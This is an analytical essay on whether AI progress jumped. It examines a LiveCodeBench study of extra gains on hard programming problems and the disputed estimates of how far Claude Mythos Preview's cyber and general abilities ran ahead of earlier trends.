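Meng and colleagues therefore turned to *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of programming contest problems that uses no harness. A model reads a problem and writes a program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test. The labels easy, medium and hard come from the contest sites' own ratings, so they don't depend on how AI models performed. If researchers inferred difficulty from the models whose progress they wanted to measure, the argument would be circular.

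The data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems. On average, the models solved 83% of the 322 easy problems, 45% of the 383 medium ones and 18% of the 350 hard ones.

First, Meng and colleagues estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone and then held it fixed. Because results on the hard problems don't affect this estimate, they can still show whether a model did better than its ability predicts.

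Next, they fitted the results on the hard problems with

logit(p) = α × ability + c + δ × new

where c is specific to each problem and reflects how easy it is, and "new" is 1 for models released since September 2024 and 0 for earlier ones. The quantity of interest is δ, the extra gain of the newer models after allowing for their higher ability. The factor α is the hard problems' discrimination. As *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains, discrimination allows some test items to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do.

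In the last step, Meng and colleagues calculated δ for several assumed values of α. A standard two-parameter model would estimate α from the data, but here a large α and a large δ have almost the same effect. Newer models are also more capable, so either one would make them do better on hard problems. When Meng and colleagues tried to estimate both, the sign of δ depended on the starting values of the calculation.

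The published results are almost exactly what we would expect if the newer models were, on average, 2 logits more able than the older ones.

| Assumed α | Extra gain δ | 2α + δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.35 | 2.45 |
| 0.83 | 0.74 | 2.40 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| 1.22 | 0 | 2.44 |

The total gain on hard problems is about 2.4 logits in every row. The data determine this total well but provide little evidence about how it divides between general ability and an extra gain on hard problems. Comparing stronger and weaker models from the same period could in principle separate the two, but there was too little information for a stable answer.

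Fitting a two-parameter model without δ and then checking whether newer models beat its predictions on hard problems also fails, although it seems safer. Meng and colleagues tried this on simulated data with a true extra gain of 0.5 logits and recovered only 0.016, because the fitted model included most of the gain in its estimates of higher ability, easier problems and higher discrimination.

Their main estimate of the extra gain is 0.40 logits, assuming that hard problems discriminate as well as the others (α = 1). They reduced it from a raw figure of 0.45 because the method returned about 0.08 in simulations with no true effect. Resampling the problems gives a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.67.

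The extra gain of 0.40, which assumes α = 1, looks more like a central estimate than a cautious one. Meng and colleagues call α = 1 conservative because they estimate α at 0.83, and a lower α means a larger extra gain. But in one of their simulations, the same kind of estimate came out at 0.83 when the true value was 1. If α were about a fifth higher than 1, the extra gain would disappear.

### The size of the extra gain

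At the average pass rate for hard problems, 0.40 logits is the difference between solving 18% and 25%. In total, the pass rate per attempt on hard problems rose from 3.8% for models from before September 2024 to 27.6% for later models. Subtracting 0.40 logits from the later rate leaves about 20%. By this rough calculation, the extra gain accounts for about 7 of the 24 percentage points, and higher overall ability accounts for the other 17.

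More attempts would not have let the older models catch up. Most of them had ten attempts at each problem, yet they solved only 7.0% of the hard ones, even when a single success counted as solving the problem. Their failures were mostly systematic: a model that failed a problem once tended to fail it again. This check doesn't cover the longer reasoning that newer models could use within a single attempt, which is part of what the study measures.

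Another concern was that the number of attempts per problem differed between models, and most newer ones had only one. The effect disappears (−0.05) if every result counts equally regardless of the number of attempts. But Meng and colleagues show that this calculation is biased, since it returned −0.09 on simulated data with a true effect of 0.45. They also analyzed the newer models with ten attempts separately from those with one, and after correcting for bias found extra gains of 0.43 and 0.50 logits, respectively.

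### How far the finding extends

The result depends heavily on OpenAI's 18 models. Without them, the extra gain before the correction for bias falls to 0.15 logits, which would raise a pass rate of 18% only to about 20%. Removing any other developer's models leaves the extra gain between 0.44 and 0.55 logits.

Meng and colleagues attribute much of this drop to a change in the mix of models. When they compared newer models only with older ones from the same developer, the extra gain was 0.52 logits. But this gain also shrinks when OpenAI's models are excluded, to 0.19 with an interval from −0.10 to 0.51, so the effect is well supported for OpenAI's models but uncertain for other developers' models.

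The interval from 0.16 to 0.67 reflects uncertainty about the choice of problems, so it applies to how these same models would do on new problems of the same kind. Generalizing to developers outside the sample requires resampling whole families of models, which widens the interval to −0.25 to 0.73. With only eleven families, this result neither confirms the effect nor is strong evidence against it.

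There are also only 14 older models to compare with. To check the result without the logistic formula, Meng and colleagues matched older and newer models with similar scores on easy and medium problems. The newer ones had 1.84 times the odds of solving a hard problem, or 0.61 logits more. But only the weaker of the newer models had matches. The strongest reasoning models account for much of the effect, and for them the result depends on the formula still holding at higher abilities.

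"Hard" is also relative. Jain and colleagues deliberately left out the most difficult contests. Their hard tier for problems from the site Codeforces stops at a rating of 1300, whereas the easy tier of *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) goes up to 2000. The study therefore provides no evidence about the most difficult contest problems, let alone network attacks that take many hours.

The effect appears in both of the study's sources of problems, at 0.79 logits on one and 0.30 on the other. Meng and colleagues name the sources as Codeforces (453 problems) and AtCoder (602 problems). The Codeforces label is probably wrong, because in May 2024 LiveCodeBench had only 9 problems from Codeforces but 235 from LeetCode, which the study doesn't mention. A wrong label wouldn't change the combined estimate. Either way, both sources consist of programming contests, so their agreement doesn't show that the effect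 extends to other fields.

Any extra gain on the hard tiers may come from a feature of the problems other than their difficulty. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* notes that models can differ systematically in which items they do relatively well on. Hard contest problems may particularly reward trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Meng and colleagues suggest that reasoning models benefit from working this way, but they did not test the idea. Reasoning models showed a larger extra gain than other models of the same period, though an earlier, less complete sample showed the opposite.

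No one seems to have published an independent replication or criticism of the study yet. A replication would be useful because Meng and colleagues tried many versions of the analysis before settling on this one. Repeating it on new material will be difficult, because the 2025 mathematics contests they tried each had results for at most two models from before September 2024, and developers have since withdrawn the leading models of that time. The newest models in the study date from July 2025, so it can't show whether the extra gain continued after that.

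### Evidence from other tasks

Two other analyses address this question, and both mostly favor a shift in level. Nguyen and Fithian's baseline gives all AI models the same slope, meaning that success falls off equally steeply for each as tasks get longer. They compared it with a version that gives each model its own slope. By 11 of 12 measures, the common slope predicted results on unseen tasks better. But the estimates of 26 separate slopes are noisy, so this comparison could miss a modest change that all newer models share.

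Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. Workers with experience in each job judged whether a model's answer was usable without edits. For leading models from 2023 and 2024, the logit of success fell by 0.27 with every tenfold increase in the time a person needs for the task. For leading models from 2025 it fell by 0.28, so the curve of success against task length moved up with almost no change in slope. Larger models had their greatest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks, which is the opposite of an extra gain on hard tasks.

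These tasks span a narrow range of difficulty for AI models, though. The logit falls by only about 0.7 from a 5-minute task to a 24-hour task, compared with about 3.1 from LiveCodeBench's easy tier to its hard tier. A change in shape would be hard to see over such a narrow range.

### A common shift can still be sudden

This test compares gains across tiers but doesn't measure how quickly they happened. A common shift, like o3's similar gains on all three of OpenAI's tiers, can come gradually or all at once. Even if a new model gained 5 logits on every tier overnight, the Rasch model would fit perfectly and δ would be zero.

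Similarly, the first result from METR's data shows that one ability can explain why the fastest gains moved to longer tasks, but not that this ability rose at a steady pace. The essay *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's results fit more than one path of growth.

The shape of the curve relating success to task length does affect how fast progress appears when progress is measured by task length. In the study of ordinary jobs, success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to 70% in 15 months, a modest gain of 0.44 logits. But the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, according to Mertens and colleagues, because success depends so little on length. If the curve were steeper, the same gain in logits would have produced far fewer doublings.

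A change in shape can be sudden or gradual. Meng and colleagues describe a continuing trend, with an extra gain on hard problems that grows by about 1.03 logits per year. But a straight line fitted to a single step would also slope upward, so this figure alone can't distinguish the two. Their other check is more informative. When they moved the dividing date from spring 2024 to the start of 2025, the uncorrected extra gain rose steadily from 0.20 to 0.67 logits. If everything had changed in September 2024, with the first reasoning models, the extra gain should have been largest with the dividing date there and smaller with a later one. This is evidence against a step at that point, but they tried no dates after the start of 2025, so a step later that year remains possible.

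## Claude Mythos Preview measured on continuous scales

The most disputed jump of recent years came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not release the model generally, largely because of its skill at breaking into software. Instead, it gave access to organizations that maintain important software, through a program named Project Glasswing. Analysts have since placed the model's cyber ability anywhere from three weeks to seven months ahead of the earlier trend. They all used continuous scales, so tier thresholds can't explain why they disagree.

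### From three weeks to seven months

The lowest estimate comes from *How good is Mythos?*, which the newsletter Point Estimate published about four weeks after the announcement. It used public results from the AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag tiers and The Last Ones, and from CyberGym and Microsoft's CTI-REALM. In CyberGym, a model reads a description of a known flaw in a program and has to write code that crashes the program. In CTI-REALM, it writes rules for detecting attacks.

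For each benchmark with enough history, the essay fitted a straight line to the logits of the record scores before Mythos Preview. The lead over the trend is then

months ahead = (model's logit − trend's logit on the same date) ÷ trend's monthly gain

The essay resampled the record scores to estimate the uncertainty and took the median across benchmarks in each resample. Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, was 1.36 months ahead, with a 90th percentile of 4.8 months. The essay describes the pooling as a sanity check rather than a formal meta-analysis.

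Later in May, the AI Security Institute compared both models with the trend in its cyber time horizons, an exponential curve fitted to the 80% horizons of the best models at each date. Both models substantially exceeded its trend estimates from November 2025 (a doubling every 8 months) and February 2026 (every 4.7 months). The Institute did not calculate how many months ahead of the trend they were or determine whether they marked a faster trend.

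The two models' horizons have no firm upper limit, but a lower limit is enough to tell whether they were above the trend, and a rough calculation can check it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If that doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about 40 minutes by early April, or 80 minutes if the best models were a full doubling ahead of Sonnet 4.5. If success falls by only 0.5 logits with each doubling of task length, a model with an 80-minute horizon would succeed at an eight-hour task about half the time and have about a 2% chance of solving six such tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the Institute's longest tasks on every attempt. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and the recorded human times are accurate, but it supports the Institute's claim that the model was above the trend.

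The highest estimate is from Epoch AI, which published its cyber index of about fifteen benchmarks on 11 June. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of a straight line through the best scores since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

The newsletter's 90th percentile for Mythos Preview is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The two analyses also disagree about whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview has the larger lead. Neither analysis's estimated sampling error is large enough to explain this much disagreement, so the data or methods must differ in some important way.

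### Two checkpoints under one name

Evaluators tested different versions of the model. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the stronger one that Project Glasswing's partners received in April. Some of the results available in early May, including those from the AI Security Institute's first tests and Microsoft's, came from the early checkpoint.

The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, which helps explain why many readers saw a tie. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the Institute's pass rates on expert tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. The top two scores are 0.13 logits apart, which is negligible on a tier with few tasks, but both are at least 0.68 logits above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March.

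Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the checkpoint matters. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead of trend when it was released, 16 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. An equally capable model dated 7 April would have been about 3.5 months ahead. The change of checkpoint therefore accounts for about half of the 7 months, and the other half is still well above the newsletter's estimate.

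### Old benchmarks and new ones

In *How good is Mythos?*, the strongest evidence against a large jump was the CyberGym results. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on the trend line, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The essay treated the benchmark as unsaturated, meaning that better models could still score higher.

Epoch AI thinks CyberGym is essentially saturated. It found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it set the maximum achievable score at 95%. It suspects the real maximum is lower, because models can often crash the program through some other flaw, and the instructions don't make clear that this doesn't count. Anthropic reported that frontier models cause a crash more than 95% of the time when any flaw counts.

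The assumed maximum strongly affects the size of the gain in logits. Opus 4.6 scored 74%.

| Highest achievable score | Gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 85% | 1.87 | 0.54 |

If the true maximum were 85%, the same scores would represent more than three times as much improvement as they seem to. The earlier trend would also steepen, but less, because earlier models scored further from the maximum.

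Taking a median across benchmarks can also hide a large gain that shows up on only some of them. If a model is 0, 0.5, 0.75, 6 and 8 months ahead on five benchmarks, the median is 0.75 months, although the average is about 3. A median protects against a single faulty benchmark, but it understates the gain when most of the benchmarks are too easy to show it.

Epoch AI's index includes two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from these two, along with the AI Security Institute's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's smart contract test.

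ExploitBench and ExploitGym may exaggerate the lead, though. Both use flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, so they partly measure the same skill twice. On ExploitBench, a model gains many points at once when it escapes the sandbox. The index assumes that each benchmark's score rises along a smooth S-shaped curve, so it may count some of that sudden rise as extra ability. The seven-month estimate could therefore be too high. The newsletter's estimate of 0.75 months is probably too low for the April checkpoint.

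### Anthropic's own trend

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview offers a different kind of evidence. Anthropic adapted the method behind Epoch AI's general index to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then looked only at its own models that had set a new company record, chose a breakpoint in the series, and fitted one straight line before it and another after it. The result is a slope ratio:

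slope ratio = rate of progress after the breakpoint ÷ rate before it

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the breakpoint, so progress seemed to have become roughly two to four times as fast.

A single unusually good model can produce such a range. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months, and each gains 2 points except the last, which gains 5. The early rate is 1 point a month. A line from the second-to-last model to the last has a slope of 2.5 points a month. Moving the breakpoint one model earlier lowers the fitted slope to 1.75, and moving it back another model lowers it to 1.45. The ratio of the later slope to the early rate therefore varies from 1.45 to 2.5, though the only change was one extra gain of 3 points. A lasting acceleration that began with the last model would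 have given the same ratios.

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the steeper slope will continue. It reports large error bars, because few of its benchmarks are hard enough for Mythos Preview, and calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. To check the result, it removed groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index at each past release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time.

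Anthropic argues that AI assistance did not cause the acceleration. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and they credited human research done without significant help from the AI models of the time. That would fit a one-time advance better than a process in which each model speeds up work on the next. But Anthropic has not published the details, so outsiders can't check this.

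A more basic problem is that the trend includes only one company's models. In the September edition of its general index, Epoch AI puts Opus 4.6 at 155.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released a month later, at 158.6. At the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, that gap equals about three months of progress. So part of Mythos Preview's improvement on Opus 4.6 only brought Anthropic up to a level OpenAI had already reached.

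*How good is Mythos?* used published benchmark results and Epoch AI's code to estimate Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's general index at 160.35. The index varies slightly between editions, but the estimate can be roughly compared with the September figures.

| Earlier model | Gain in points | Gain in months of progress | Months between the models | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
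| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Mythos Preview is more than two months early when measured from Anthropic's previous best model, but only about two weeks early when measured from the best model of any developer. According to the essay's reading of Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview was 5 to 7 months ahead of the company's own trend.

This can't explain the results of the AI Security Institute or Epoch AI's cyber index, because both trends include models from several developers. Their results depend more on when the trend begins. Lyptus Research's separate series has the same problem. The Decoder reports that its doubling time is 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, so the same lead equals 1.7 times as many months when measured against the longer trend.

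### Announcement dates and budgets

Trend comparisons also need a date for each model. *How good is Mythos?* notes that it dated Mythos Preview by its announcement but other models by their general release. Developers have often shown results or given selected customers access before general release, as OpenAI did with o3, so dating only Mythos Preview by its announcement makes it look early compared with the other models.

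Moving the date changes the lead by the same number of months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first generally available model of the Mythos family, on 9 June. Using that date for Mythos Preview would subtract about two months, which would erase the essay's 0.75-month lead but leave about 5 months of Epoch AI's 7-month lead. Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February, and counting from then would add about 1.4 months if that version was equally capable.

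The right date depends on the question. For the speed of research, the date when the model first existed is best. For the danger from ordinary users, even 9 June is too early, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that Fable 5's safeguards pass cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. (Mythos 5 is the same model without those safeguards, and only selected partners can use it.)

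The comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also depends on whether evaluators hold tokens or money constant. The newsletter estimates that GPT-5.5 costs a fifth to a fourth as much per token, so it could use four to five times as many tokens for the same money. That could matter a lot on long attacks. In a summary of later work, AISI reports that raising the limit on computation also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

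### Cyber ability and general ability

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different abilities. In May, a METR time-horizon chart that included Mythos Preview caused alarm online. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about rapid AI progress, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off trend in general capability. He cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam based on Epoch AI's general index.

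The other estimates of general ability mostly support him. The newsletter's first estimate on that index put Mythos Preview about one month ahead, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. After the essay replaced a flawed coding benchmark and added several more benchmarks, the estimated lead rose to two months, with a range from 0.3 to 4.5 months.

METR's software results are also consistent with an unbroken trend. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February implies about 17 hours for a model in early April. METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The AI Security Institute calculates that including Mythos Preview only shortens the doubling time of METR's 80% horizons from 4.2 to 4 months.

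Marcus also objects that success half the time is a low standard, and that METR's suite would have plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. This is a fair criticism of claims that the model can reliably do a day's work. But the low standard does not explain the cyber results, because the Institute also found both models above trend at 80% success. His objection that software tasks do not represent general intelligence is stronger, and it applies even more to cyber tasks.

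SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that the newsletter replaced, shows how misleading a single test can be. Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% was ten months ahead of the trend, but the trend was very flat because record scores had barely moved for almost a year. OpenAI had found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks, some of which reject correct solutions. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have solved at least 50 of the faulty ones. The newsletter suggests that memorization may explain this. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Anthropic did not consider memorization the main reason for the improvement, but argues that this is hard to reconcile with the faults and the long plateau.

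### Writing exploits and finding flaws

Cyber ability also consists of several skills. An attacker needs both vulnerability discovery, which is finding a flaw in software, and exploit development, which is turning a known flaw into a working attack. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index measure exploit development, so its estimate of 7 months applies mainly to that skill.

Anthropic's own tests also found a large gain. In one, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into a serious attack 1% of the time and Mythos Preview 72% of the time, a difference of about 5.5 logits. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that the test imitated Firefox without critical parts of its defenses. Mythos Preview would therefore probably succeed less often against the real browser. But missing defenses would help both models, so they don't obviously explain the large gap between them.

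The evidence on vulnerability discovery is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the severe flaws that 21 notable organizations recorded in CVE, a public system for tracking vulnerabilities. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the June total at around 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. These counts may still grow because organizations often publish flaws long after finding them.

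The spike can't show how much better the model is, because spending rose at the same time:

flaws found = amount spent on searching × flaws found per dollar

The May count was about 3.6 times the 2025 average. If spending on the search also rose 3.6-fold, an older model would have found just as many at the same yield per dollar. Anthropic offered Project Glasswing's partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. Nobody has published how much these organizations spent on comparable searches before. Running an older model on the same code with the same budget would separate the effect of the new model from the effect of any increase in spending.

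Epoch AI found signs that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic highlighted as Mythos Preview's discoveries. But recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large codebase. The developers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. This may mean that earlier tools were nearly as good, or that curl had few flaws left to find.

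An Anthropic test based on OSS-Fuzz compares models independently of how much companies spent. Models must find flaws and exploit them, and a crash counts as the lowest level of success. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8, which came out in late May. The difference is 0.7 logits in Mythos Preview's favor, but the test is private and doesn't measure finding flaws separately from exploiting them.

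Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's clearest advantages in discovery are fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious. The model's skill at writing exploits helps reduce false alarms, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. This could matter a great deal because people would have fewer reports to check, but it is not evidence of a seven-month lead in finding flaws.

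### Models released since April

Later models can help distinguish a one-time gain from a faster trend. In the example with gains of 2, 2 and 5 points, the next model would gain about 2 points if the 5 was a one-time gain and about 5 if progress had sped up.

Anthropic made this comparison in June on its own index, where Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9. Both were a similar distance above the old trend, so Anthropic concluded that the trend had shifted upward once and then continued at its earlier slope. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which came out after Mythos Preview, were still on the old trend. The evidence for a single shift is limited, because the 95% intervals of the two Mythos scores overlap widely (157.3 to 165.4 and 156.2 to 162.8).

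Epoch AI's general index includes more developers. A straight line fitted to the eleven record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to March 2026 rises by about 13.4 points a year. Later models compare with that line as follows.

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Index | Position relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 2.1 months ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 1.2 months ahead |
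| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 1.0 month behind |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 1.0 month behind |

Each index value is uncertain by about 3 points, or almost three months of progress, so none of these differences is clear on its own. The two July models also did not set records, and most such models should fall below a line through record scores. It is better to compare the line with the record, which was still Fable 5's 162.5 in late July, when the line had reached 162.8. General progress was therefore slightly ahead of trend in April but back on it by July.

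Cyber ability doesn't seem to have kept accelerating after April either, at least within Anthropic's Mythos family. Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. Its crash rate on the OSS-Fuzz test was 80%, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview.

Other developers' models are harder to compare with a trend. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, had solved 34, so the gain was about 1.2 logits. But two OpenAI models aren't enough to establish a trend on this suite, so we can't tell whether Astra reached its score earlier than expected.

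The AI Security Institute (AISI) trend could help place newer models, but AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 shows no new estimate of the doubling time. In its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI had warned that test environments without defenses would soon be so easy that they could no longer be used to distinguish the best models or assess trends.

The time open models take to match Mythos Preview could provide another check on the size of its lead. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, leading open models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. The strongest, GLM-5.2, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. If that gap holds, open models should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. A much longer delay would suggest that Mythos Preview's lead was unusually large,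 although open-model developers could also fall behind for other reasons.

### A break in the trend for exploit development

Mythos Preview was clearly a jump in the weakest sense, a large difference between consecutive measurements. For exploit development, the evidence also supports a break in the trend. Epoch AI's 90% interval excludes zero, the Institute's time horizons support the same conclusion on a different scale, and GPT-5.5 also exceeded both trends.

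The size of the break is much less certain. Analysts studied Mythos Preview closely because its results stood out, and the most striking result in a long series tends to owe something to chance, so its true lead may be somewhat smaller than the 7 months Epoch AI estimated. Even a lead of three months, the lower end of the interval, would considerably surprise people who had planned for the earlier trend.

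The evidence is not enough to say whether Claude Mythos Preview broke the trend in vulnerability discovery. Estimates of its general ability are close enough to the trend that ordinary variation could explain the difference.

None of these results shows that ability changed abruptly, the strongest sense of "jump". In cyber ability, the early checkpoint was between Opus 4.6 and the April version, so at least part of the gain came in stages. Only more closely spaced checkpoints could show whether ability rose steadily or suddenly between those stages.
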